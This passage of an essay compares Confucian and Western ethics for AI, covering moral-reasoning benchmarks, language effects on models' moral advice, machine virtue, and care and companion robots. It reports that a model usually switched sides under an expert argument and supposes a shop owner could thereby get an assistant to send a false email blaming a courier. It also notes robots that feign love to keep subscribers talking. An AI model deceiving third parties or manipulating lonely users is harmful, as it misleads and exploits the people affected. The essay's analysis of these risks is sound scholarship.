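| Kant's deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotle's virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier argues that morality consists of the rules self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

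The researchers suggest that models do better with Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them so much, or because of how developers train models on people's preferences. Kant's and Bentham's theories may also be easier to apply in a recognisable way. An answer about whether someone is being treated merely as a means is plainly Kantian, whereas good Aristotelian judgment can look like ordinary good sense.

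Kant's lead over Aristotle's virtue ethics also depends on what the researchers scored. It is 7.9 points for the reasoning but only 3.9 for the final answers. For commercial models, the "reasoning" is usually a summary supplied by the company, and some of these summaries give little detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for its Aristotelian reasoning and 74.6 for its Aristotelian answers.

All five theories are Western. This is not very surprising, since 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada. About one was Korean and none was Chinese, although philosophers of any nationality may know the *Mencius*.

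A Confucian rubric for the late parcel might give three points for recognising what the assistant owes the owner and the courier, give two for raising the problem privately before refusing, and deduct two for scolding. Xunzi and the *Record of Ritual* differ on what to do if persuasion fails, so the rubric's writers would have to choose between them. *MOREBENCH* handles this problem for Western theories by testing Bentham's utilitarianism rather than utilitarianism in general, and a Confucian rubric could specify Xunzi in the same way.

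A model that can reason within a theory won't necessarily stick to it. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a model's own reasoning with an expert's argument for the action it had not chosen. The open model GPT-oss-120b then switched sides about 81% of the time, compared with 2% when the expert's argument supported its original choice. The arguments were good, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that a shop owner with a clever enough argument for blaming the courier could persuade a Kantian assistant to send the email.

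### What changes with the language

Users rarely tell an assistant which moral theory to apply, but the language they write in can affect its answers. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang gave GPT the same psychological questions in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese put more weight on people's ties to others and less on their independence, and relied more on context to explain events. ERNIE, a Chinese model, showed the same pattern. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person could also shift its answers.

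This is good evidence that moral advice could change with the language, but weaker evidence that the advice becomes more Confucian. Valuing one's ties to others is compatible with both covering up a father's theft of a sheep and urging him to return it, so testing for a Confucian shift would require asking the model about that case.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues turned the car-accident choices of the Moral Machine survey into short dilemmas in more than 100 languages and gave them to 19 models. A model's choices matched people's choices considerably better in some languages than in others. A user who switches from English to Vietnamese may therefore get different moral advice without any warning.

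A model isn't always better for matching people more closely. The survey measured whether people would rather save those of higher social status, so a model that ignored status would score lower wherever people cared about it. A difference between languages is more clearly a problem when nobody intended or can explain it.

A model's country of origin seems to matter less than one might expect. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, compile their own and other researchers' results on Chinese and Western models. They reprint results from Jiaqing Yuan and colleagues (2024), who gave models dilemmas in which two good things conflict. Overall, the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and the community over the individual 72% of the time, and Chinese and Western models had much the same preferences.

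The preference for truth over loyalty matches the view of the governor of She, who admired the son for testifying against his father. A Confucian could object that the choice is badly framed, because remonstrance is supposed to be both loyal and truthful. The preference for the community doesn't fit the common assumption that Western models favour individuals.

A version of Llama 3 with extra training on Chinese text answered surveys about values more like Chinese respondents did, but hardly more like American ones. In a separate project, researchers fine-tuned models to predict how people in different countries answer the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.613 to 0.823. The score was still 0.786 when the researchers put the wrong country in the question, so most of the improvement came from learning how people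 in general answer surveys, and only a little from learning how countries differ.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, often more than once. The results show that language and training data can change a model's moral outlook, but not how much they affect the assistants people use in late 2026.

Matching Chinese survey answers perfectly would not make a model Confucian. Surveys record what people think, and Confucius didn't always agree with the people around him. For example, he kept the old form of bowing to the ruler after most people had changed it, which a model trained to copy the majority would not have done.

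### Tan Zhi-Xuan's case for looking further

In *AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism, and the Relevance of Non-Western Philosophy* (2021), the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan argued that work on AI alignment should draw on a wider range of philosophy. Tan thought the field had settled too early on a few assumptions, such as that rationality means maximising expected utility and that reason only serves desires people already have. Tan compared this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

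Tan also argued that relying on one moral theory is risky because nobody can be sure which is right. People who hold other views will have to live with these systems and may resist them if they had no say, and they are also owed respect as equals. Tan suggested that the field might learn, for example, from Confucian thought about how people pick up norms by taking part in shared practices, which is roughly the role of li.

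The arguments about politics and respect support consulting people outside the West, but not necessarily reading their classics. An engineer in Singapore may be a utilitarian who has never read the *Analects*. The streetlight argument is a better reason to read those classics, and the missing fifth constitution is a fair example. The two constitutions based on Aristotle left out the loyal subordinate who objects, an omission any reader of Xunzi would have noticed.

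A sceptic could rightly reply that Western writers also know about loyal objection, for instance from professional ethics, and that old texts contain much that nobody should put into a machine. These are reasons to argue about each idea on its merits, as Tan also wanted.

### Standards for an assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticised the common practice of aligning AI systems with people's preferences. A preference shows which option someone would choose, but not what they value about it. Some values, perhaps including Mrs Lin's dignity and her safety, may be impossible to rank on a single scale. Standard decision theory also has no test for which preferences are acceptable, so the shop owner could use it to work out how to get a convincing lie at the lowest cost.

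"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposed aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role has negotiated and agreed on. Different systems could then follow different standards and serve different purposes, as long as the standards benefited people on all sides and limited harm.

Human professions already work somewhat like this. An accountant who produces whatever figures the client prefers is a bad accountant, even if the client is pleased. Similarly, a shop's AI assistant would serve the owner within limits that customers and couriers could also accept. No courier would accept a standard that allowed the assistant to blame couriers for other people's mistakes.

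The proposal sounds Confucian because it attaches duties to roles, but its standards bind because the people they affect agree to them, which is closer to Scanlon than to Mencius. In the *Analects*, by contrast, a son doesn't negotiate what he owes his father. Both views could still lead to the same instructions for the assistant about the courier.

One objection is that the negotiation still depends on preferences, since owners will ask for obedient assistants and couriers for honest ones. This is partly right, but people who negotiate a standard have to offer reasons that others can accept, and the agreed standard can bind owners even when they would prefer a lie. An assistant that follows such a standard differs from one that tries to satisfy whatever its user wants at the time.

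Unequal power is a more serious problem. In practice, AI companies write the standards and large customers influence them, while couriers are unlikely even to hear about the negotiation. Existing roles can't be trusted to fill the gap, since some are unjust. If the proposal means that people *would* agree under fair conditions, somebody has to decide what fairness requires, which brings back the disagreements the negotiation was supposed to settle.

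A general-purpose assistant's role is also hard to define. The same model may tutor, keep books, and listen to someone whose marriage is ending. Standards from established professions help with the bookkeeping but less with the conversation about the marriage, because a friend may take sides and a counsellor usually shouldn't, and the user may not have decided which they want.

These objections don't make preferences a better target, because companies also decide whose preferences to collect, and a single user's preferences can be as unclear as the assistant's role. Developers could start with narrow jobs and write the standards as weighted criteria, as the philosophers did for the scenarios in *MOREBENCH*. Couriers and customers should help set the weights for a shop's assistant, because if only shop owners set them, the assistant could get full marks and still send the email.

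## Whether machines can be virtuous, and what roles to give them

Suppose the shop's assistant never sends the false email, and for three years it points out unpacked parcels, drafts honest apologies, and blames the courier only when the courier is at fault. The owner would call an employee with that record honest, but some philosophers would say that the assistant only behaves honestly. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because cheating is bad for business, though he has no particular love of honesty.

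The difference between being virtuous and only behaving virtuously matters because a shopkeeper who is honest only for profit will presumably cheat once cheating pays better. It also affects which jobs people should give to machines. A person who needs care may not mind if a robot behaves kindly without being kind while it lifts her out of the bath, but she may mind if it keeps her company every evening in place of her son.

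### Behaving well and being good

In 2022 the philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued that robots can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous. They use Aristotle's standard, under which a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons and with the right feelings, and uses practical wisdom to judge what the circumstances call for. A machine can do the right thing by copying good people, but Constantinescu and Crisp hold that it lacks the reasons, the feelings and the practical wisdom, at least with current AI technology.

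A functionalist would question whether machines must lack these things. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes the injured creature pull away and want relief. Suppose something in the assistant responds to signs that a lie would mislead a customer, outweighs the owner's wish for an easy excuse, and leads the assistant to object. On this view, the assistant cares about honesty, whatever the assistant is made of.

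Functionalism doesn't imply that present machines are virtuous, though. Aristotle says that a virtuous person acts from a firm and unchanging character, whereas the open model in the *MOREBENCH* experiment usually switched sides when researchers gave it a good argument for the other side. A concern for honesty that gives way so easily doesn't function as honesty does in a good person. A functionalist could therefore agree with Constantinescu and Crisp about such a model, but would expect the answer to change as engineers build steadier ones.

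Critics of functionalism reply that caring also involves feeling, and that a machine could do everything a caring person does without feeling anything. Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, raises this problem with a "Mencian test", described in City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*. He asks whether an AI that recognised suffering and gave the perfect compassionate response would have shown moral intelligence or only a convincing simulation of it.

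Mencius can help with marking this test. He counts the alarm people feel for the child at the well as compassion because they aren't seeking anyone's praise. A habit learned through praise can last without it, as when a girl whose parents praised her for sharing grows up to share when nobody is watching. Training language models partly on people's approval may not rule out compassion, then, even though it seems to encourage the wrong motive. The test would need cases in which the machine gains nothing by acting compassionately and can't tell that it is being marked, though even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it had felt alarmed.

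### A virtuous vacuum cleaner

Chenyang Li (2025) argues in *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems* that machines can have virtues, though of a different kind from ours. In the Portuguese version, *Uma diferença fundamental entre seres humanos virtuosos e sistemas de IA robótica* (2026), he grants that Constantinescu and Crisp may be right about what Aristotle meant by a virtuous *person*. But the Greek word for virtue, *arete*, also applies to things that perform their function well, such as a knife that cuts well. The Chinese word *de* (德) has a similar range, and Confucius says that people praise a fine horse for its *de*, not its strength (14.33).

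In this sense, a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans thoroughly is virtuous. Li gives another example, Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal. Hospitals and care homes in about 30 countries have used it as therapy, for instance for people with dementia. Li credits it with patience, gentleness and reliability.

Chenyang Li also considers the objection that robots can't be virtuous because they lack moral agency, meaning intention, understanding and moral reasoning. He calls it circular because it assumes a definition of virtue that requires those abilities. This isn't quite fair, since Aristotle had a reason for his stricter definition. Without it, a person who does the right thing by accident would count as virtuous. Li and his opponents could agree on every fact about Paro and still disagree about whether to call it virtuous.

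Under the looser definition, a program that writes convincing scam messages would also count as virtuous, because it performs its function well. Chenyang Li notices a similar problem with rules. In a design inspired by Xunzi, as Li reads him, the machine would follow the rules it had learned and pursue its assigned goals, whatever they were. A design inspired by Mencius could instead give priority to doing no harm. Virtues of function seem to need this Mencian safeguard, because a function can be bad.

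In Li's view, machines lack *comprehensive* virtue. They have specific purposes and therefore specific virtues, while people, whatever their jobs, also have the task of living well. Confucius's student Zilu had the particular virtue of bravery. Ren includes respect, tolerance, trustworthiness, diligence and kindness (17.6), and Li reads it as the aim of a whole human life. Similarly, for Aristotle, playing the flute well doesn't make anyone a good human being. Li considers how people and machines acquire virtue a less important difference. People have to become good through habit or self-cultivation, whereas customers can return a defective robot, but a robot vacuum cleaner also improves as it maps a new home.

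This fits vacuum cleaners better than general-purpose assistants, which may both tutor children and advise on marriages. Li could answer that more functions don't bring a machine closer to virtue, just as learning more instruments doesn't make a musician a better person. *Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence* offers him some support. It proposes judging virtue both by how an action turns out in a particular case and by how the disposition behind it fares over the agent's whole life. An assistant that forgets each conversation has no such life, but one that kept its memories and commitments for years would have something closer to it, so the difference may be less fundamental than Li's title suggests.

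A machine's virtues might also be unlike ours. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* predicts this for a hypothetical strong AI, because its body, needs and sense of time would differ from a human's. Paro's patience is a small example. People admire a nurse who patiently answers the same question for the ninth time although she is tired and has other work to do. Paro doesn't get tired and has nothing else to do, so whatever makes it good company isn't quite the quality they admire in her.

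### Vessels and village worthies

Confucians have a further reason for doubt, because they think people become good through their relationships. Seok asks whether "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron. According to *Analects* 2.12, a gentleman is not a vessel. Seok takes "vessel" to mean a limited tool, and a computer program looks very much like one. People acquire ren, yi and li by living out their roles with each other. If processing information doesn't put a program in any relationship, it can't acquire them. Seok also reports Sor-Hoon Tan's criticism that AI lacks human relationships, and that without them even an expert system for virtue would only serve its users' needs.

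Seok replies that this depends partly on design. In 2024 he thought that systems such as ChatGPT treated their users generically and anonymously, but that a developer could make a system someone's adviser or companion, and it could learn what that role requires with that person. He leaves open whether a computer could have anything like the Confucian heart-mind. His reply shows that a machine can keep track of a relationship, as Mrs Lin's robot can by learning that she hates fuss. Tan would still want to know whether the machine is *in* a relationship, and as far as anyone knows, the robot won't miss Mrs Lin when she dies.

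Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, whom Seok cites in support, gave a functionalist answer in 2023. They argue that a robot could take part in Confucian relationships if its inferences and behaviour were similar enough to ours, because it would lack nothing that matters. They accept that the robots of the time were far from this. They also consider the objection that a robot without inner feeling would be like the "village worthy", whom Confucius calls a thief of virtue (17.13). They reply that the village worthy's fault is the hypocrisy of pretending to have feelings, which a robot needn't do.

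Mencius's description of the village worthy weakens this reply. In 7B37 nobody can find anything to criticise in the man, everyone likes him, and he believes he is right. According to Mencius, Confucius hates him as he hates weeds that people might mistake for seedlings. The harm comes from his resemblance to a good man, even if he isn't pretending. People who live with an agreeable machine could likewise come to mistake agreeableness for goodness, even if its maker says clearly that it feels nothing.

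### The hold that machines have over people

Machines already have some influence over people, whether or not norms can bind machines. Redaelli's *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity* starts from a 2020 article by Eric Fourneret and Blaise Yvert that describes how this happens. Algorithms set standards that people come to think of as normal, recommend things based on people's past behaviour, and predict so well that people defer to them. For instance, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant may find it hard to disagree.

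Redaelli thinks this force is real but falls short of normativity. He combines the philosopher Don Ihde's idea that people deal with a robot or chatbot as a "quasi-other", more than a tool but less than another person, with Korsgaard's test of reflective endorsement. He concludes that a machine's recommendation is only *quasi*-normative until a person approves it.

His example is the ultrasound scan. Scans give expectant parents a decision to make, and now that scans exist, refusing one is a decision too. But a scan that reveals a serious illness doesn't oblige the parents to end the pregnancy.

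Korsgaard's test doesn't separate machines from people as clearly as Redaelli needs. A friend's advice also has to survive reflection, so by that test it would be quasi-normative. Darwall's idea of standing separates them better. If Mrs Lin asks her son to visit, she has the standing to ask and he owes her an answer. If her robot puts her risk of a fall at 90% and recommends a nursing home, he should take the figure seriously, but he can reject the recommendation without wronging the robot. In practice, a worried son may just accept the recommendation, and then calling it quasi-normative won't have protected his mother.

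### Rites instead of rights

Even if nobody can wrong a robot, there may still be limits on how people should treat it. The robot maker Boston Dynamics set off a debate about this when it released a video of employees kicking a humanoid robot called Atlas and hitting it with a hockey stick. Some philosophers think that robots could have rights, but Kim and Strudler propose giving them Confucian rites instead.

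They define a rite, such as shaking hands, as a series of connected acts with a symbolic meaning, usually performed by more than one agent. By performing it, the participants recognise the value of what they are doing together and take a stance toward each other. A rites-bearer is an agent that observes rites, and it has the duties that go with its part in them.

They compare people working with a robot to a basketball team, an example from the philosopher Craig Ihara. If the point guard doesn't pass to an unmarked centre, she has played badly, and any teammate can complain, but the centre doesn't claim a *right* to the ball. In the same way, an engineer who recklessly endangers the robot Atlas fails in a duty to the team but doesn't violate any right of the robot's. Kicking Atlas to test its balance is probably fine, while kicking it for fun would be bad for the engineer's character.

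Kim and Strudler want to stop people and robots from becoming opponents. Someone who tells their spouse "I have a right not to wash the dishes" is treating the spouse like a stranger, and they fear that giving robots rights would have a similar effect. They think a robot can have authority, as warehouse software does when it directs workers, as long as it is competent, it creates value for everyone involved, and the workers can object when it doesn't.

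They also quote *Analects* 5.4, where Confucius calls his student Zigong a vessel and, when Zigong asks what sort, says a jade vessel for sacrifices. In their reading, the vessel is sacred because of its part in the ceremony. Together with 2.12, this passage suggests a modest Confucian position that a robot may be only a vessel, but that people should handle some vessels with care.

Joel Feinberg's defence of rights points to a weakness in the proposal. If Vik humiliates his colleague Matt, everyone in the office can say that Vik did wrong, but Matt has a complaint that the others don't have. Kim and Strudler answer that in a team the complaint belongs to everyone. This is true of a missed pass, but it is little comfort to Matt. It would be even less comfort to a warehouse worker who injured her back keeping up with the software, because her teammates might be happy with the team's results.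 Kim and Strudler concede that the Confucian model suits families and teams, and that people should fall back on rights elsewhere. The worker may need rights inside the team too, but giving her rights doesn't require giving the software any.

They add, for readers who reject functionalism, that people can treat something without consciousness as sacred, as many Japanese people treat mountains. They also argue that people degrade themselves by mistreating machines made in their own image. These are reasons to respect robots, but they don't show that robots can be rites-bearers, since a mountain can be sacred without observing any rites.

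### Ritual and the loss of moral skill

Pak-Hang Wong looks to ritual to protect people's own virtues. He starts with what Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. People learn to care for others by doing it and seeing how the others react. If machines take over the work, people get less practice and may lose the skill. Vallor would still use care robots for the tasks that wear carers out, so that the carers can concentrate on the rest.

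Wong thinks the remedy depends on how people acquire virtues, and he compares three accounts that the philosopher Nancy Snow distinguishes. On a "folk" account, people become kind or fair as a by-product of trying to be good nurses or teachers. But if robots did those jobs better, people would have no reason to keep trying. On another account, virtue resembles skill at chess, which takes deliberate effort. This explains what people lose through deskilling, but it makes each user responsible for choosing technology wisely, and few users have that much control. On the Confucian account, people become good by growing up in a shared way of life, with rituals that specify in some detail how to treat a guest or an elderly parent. A community that neglects these rituals loses part of its understanding of what it means to care for someone.

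Wong therefore wants designers to fit machines into rituals. Ritual could determine which roles robots may take under Liu's first precept, and what counts as moral improvement under her precept about benevolence. Mrs Lin's robot might cook dinner, for example, but let her son serve it to her. Machines could also remind people of their manners. Wong's example, borrowed from the designer Kristina Niedderer, is a mobile phone that shouts back at people who talk too loudly in public.

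Wong treats deskilling as a risk and gives no evidence that machines have already caused it. He mentions a suggestion that children who order voice assistants about may become rude to people, but doesn't claim to have shown it. He also admits that ritual is conservative and might not keep up with radical changes. Elsewhere he reports that Chenyang Li calls ritual a "cultural grammar", and grammar changes too, though usually without anyone planning it.

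A more serious worry is that in many families, daughters and daughters-in-law did most of the washing and feeding. Robots designed to preserve these rituals of care could also preserve that arrangement, unless the family decides to share the work differently when the robot arrives.

### Who should look after Mrs Lin

In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (April 2026), the philosopher Daniel Bell proposes purposes for AI based on "Confucian Communism", his name for China's mainstream political culture. He says Confucians and Communists both want to free people from having to struggle for material goods. Confucians would use that freedom for humane and harmonious relationships, starting with the family, while Communists, following Marx, would use it for creative work.

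| Technology | What Confucians would want | What Communists would want |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Passengers spend the journey talking with people they love | Passengers write or paint instead of driving |
| Robot carers | Elderly and disabled people get better time with their families, without the illusion that the robot loves them | People can do creative things that would otherwise be difficult, such as cooking a magnificent meal |
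| AI teachers | A second choice, for places where circumstances rule out human teachers | Students develop their creativity, and AI doesn't displace it |

Bell suggests that designers could make robot carers ugly rather than cute to avoid the illusion of affection. This would rule out Paro, whose appeal depends on looking like a baby seal. For someone with dementia who no longer recognises her visitors, being fond of the robot may be most of the benefit. Bell's advice makes more sense for Mrs Lin, who is lucid and has a son.

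Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, set a similar limit. They would let a robot lift an elderly parent, because this is simply using a thing, but they would not let a son have it imitate his conversation so that he can skip a visit. They quote the *Record of Ritual*, which says that a son's deep love for his parents shows in his expression and manner, and they don't think a machine can show it for him. They accept that robots could give families more time, but count this as a benefit only if the family spends the time together. Mrs Lin's son would therefore gain nothing that a Confucian should value if he used his free evenings to work late.

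A defender of care robots could reply that the choice is often between a robot and nobody. To argue that meeting people's physical needs isn't enough, Qiu and Cheng cite research that links loneliness to a 26% higher risk of death. They doubt that a robot's scripted conversation helps with loneliness. But if it helps even a little, the same figure is a reason to let a robot talk to a woman who has no children, or whose children live abroad. Bell allows AI teachers when circumstances rule out human ones, and a similar exception for companionship seems right.

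The harder case is a son who could visit. If he buys a robot for the evenings when he is busy, he may find it easier not to visit. Qiu and Cheng warn about this, and their argument depends heavily on whether families visit less once they have a robot, but they cite no evidence on that question.

### Robots as partners

The fiercest dispute is over robots as romantic partners. Fang Xudong defended them in a 2024 article that Qiu and Cheng set out to answer. He identified the core virtues of a Confucian wife as gentleness, obedience and loyalty, and argued that programmers could give a robot all three. In his view, a robot's servitude wrongs nobody because a robot is an object, so Confucians could keep this ideal without oppressing women.

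Other Confucian scholars disagreed with Fang. Wang Pei, Bell's co-author on the book *Just Hierarchy*, replied that Fang's view is closer to individualism than to Confucianism, because the man with the robot avoids the human relationship of husband and wife. Chen Ming objected that a wife's virtues belong to a relationship meant to produce children. Qiu and Cheng added that Fang considers only what men want, and that the early texts stress a husband's respect for his wife.

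Loyalty also poses a problem for Fang's argument. The robot's servitude is harmless only if the robot is a mere object, but a mere object can be loyal only in the sense in which a vacuum cleaner can be virtuous. If the robot were loyal in the way people want a partner to be, it would be much less clear that owning it wrongs nobody.

Qiu and Cheng base their case largely on two Confucian ideas. One is sincerity (*cheng*, 誠), which includes not deceiving oneself. They think people can love a robot only by believing that it understands them while knowing that it is a machine. The other is *shengsheng* (生生), or generativity, which covers both having children and bringing them up to be good. A robot can't have children, and Qiu and Cheng think it can't give children a moral education either.

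Talking to a machine for company need not involve self-deception. A reader can cry over a novel without believing that the heroine exists. Confucius sacrificed to the dead as if they were present (3.12), and Xunzi's gentleman performs the rain sacrifice without expecting it to bring rain. The historian Michael Puett describes ritual as creating an "as if" space in which people train their feelings. A widower could talk to a machine in the evenings in much the same spirit. But a funeral ends and the mourners go home together, while a company that charges him a monthly subscription has a reason to keep him talking. If the company also sells him a robot that says it loves him, it can't use Kim and Strudler's defence that robots needn't pretend.

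The argument from generativity is too broad, because it counts equally against a marriage between two people in their seventies, which few Confucians today would want to forbid. It also has little force against treating a robot as a friend, since people don't generally expect to have children with their friends.

### Whether the proposals need Confucius

Many of these proposals don't depend on Confucian premises. Kant thought people should not be cruel to animals because it hardens them toward other people, which is close to Kim and Strudler's reason for not kicking Atlas for fun. A Kantian could also object to a cute robot that misleads Mrs Lin about its affection, and a utilitarian would want her son to visit if she is lonely. Bell takes half of his framework from Marx and suggests that places with overlapping traditions could also consider his proposals.

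In *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻*, an article about human dignity in the age of AI, the Chinese philosopher Tong Shijun (童世骏, 2026) argues that people should let AI be their assistant, or at most their agent, but never their master. He quotes both Pascal, who called man a thinking reed, and Mencius, who says that the senses can lead people astray and that the heart's task is to think (6A15), though either quotation would be enough to support his conclusion.

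To see what the Confucian premises add, suppose Mrs Lin's son hires a woman to sit with his mother every evening instead of buying a robot. She is good at the job and becomes truly fond of Mrs Lin. The worry about an illusion of affection disappears, and if Mrs Lin is happy, a utilitarian has little reason to object. Qiu and Cheng would presumably still think the son was failing in his duty, because they hold that only a child can give a parent what a child owes. This objection therefore isn't specific to machines. Western philosophers can also defend special duties to parents, for instance on grounds of gratitude, but Confucians start from such duties.

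Generativity is the premise hardest to derive from Kant or Mill. Its closest Western equivalent is probably the Catholic teaching that marriage should be open to having children, which many Western designers would find just as foreign.

Designers could more easily adopt Wong's attention to ritual. A Kantian or a utilitarian might be satisfied if Mrs Lin has agreed to the robot and gets her tea hot. Wong would also ask who brings the tea, how they hand it to her, and whether they sit down with her afterwards. Western ethicists of technology have seldom asked such questions, though Kant's and Mill's theories allow them.
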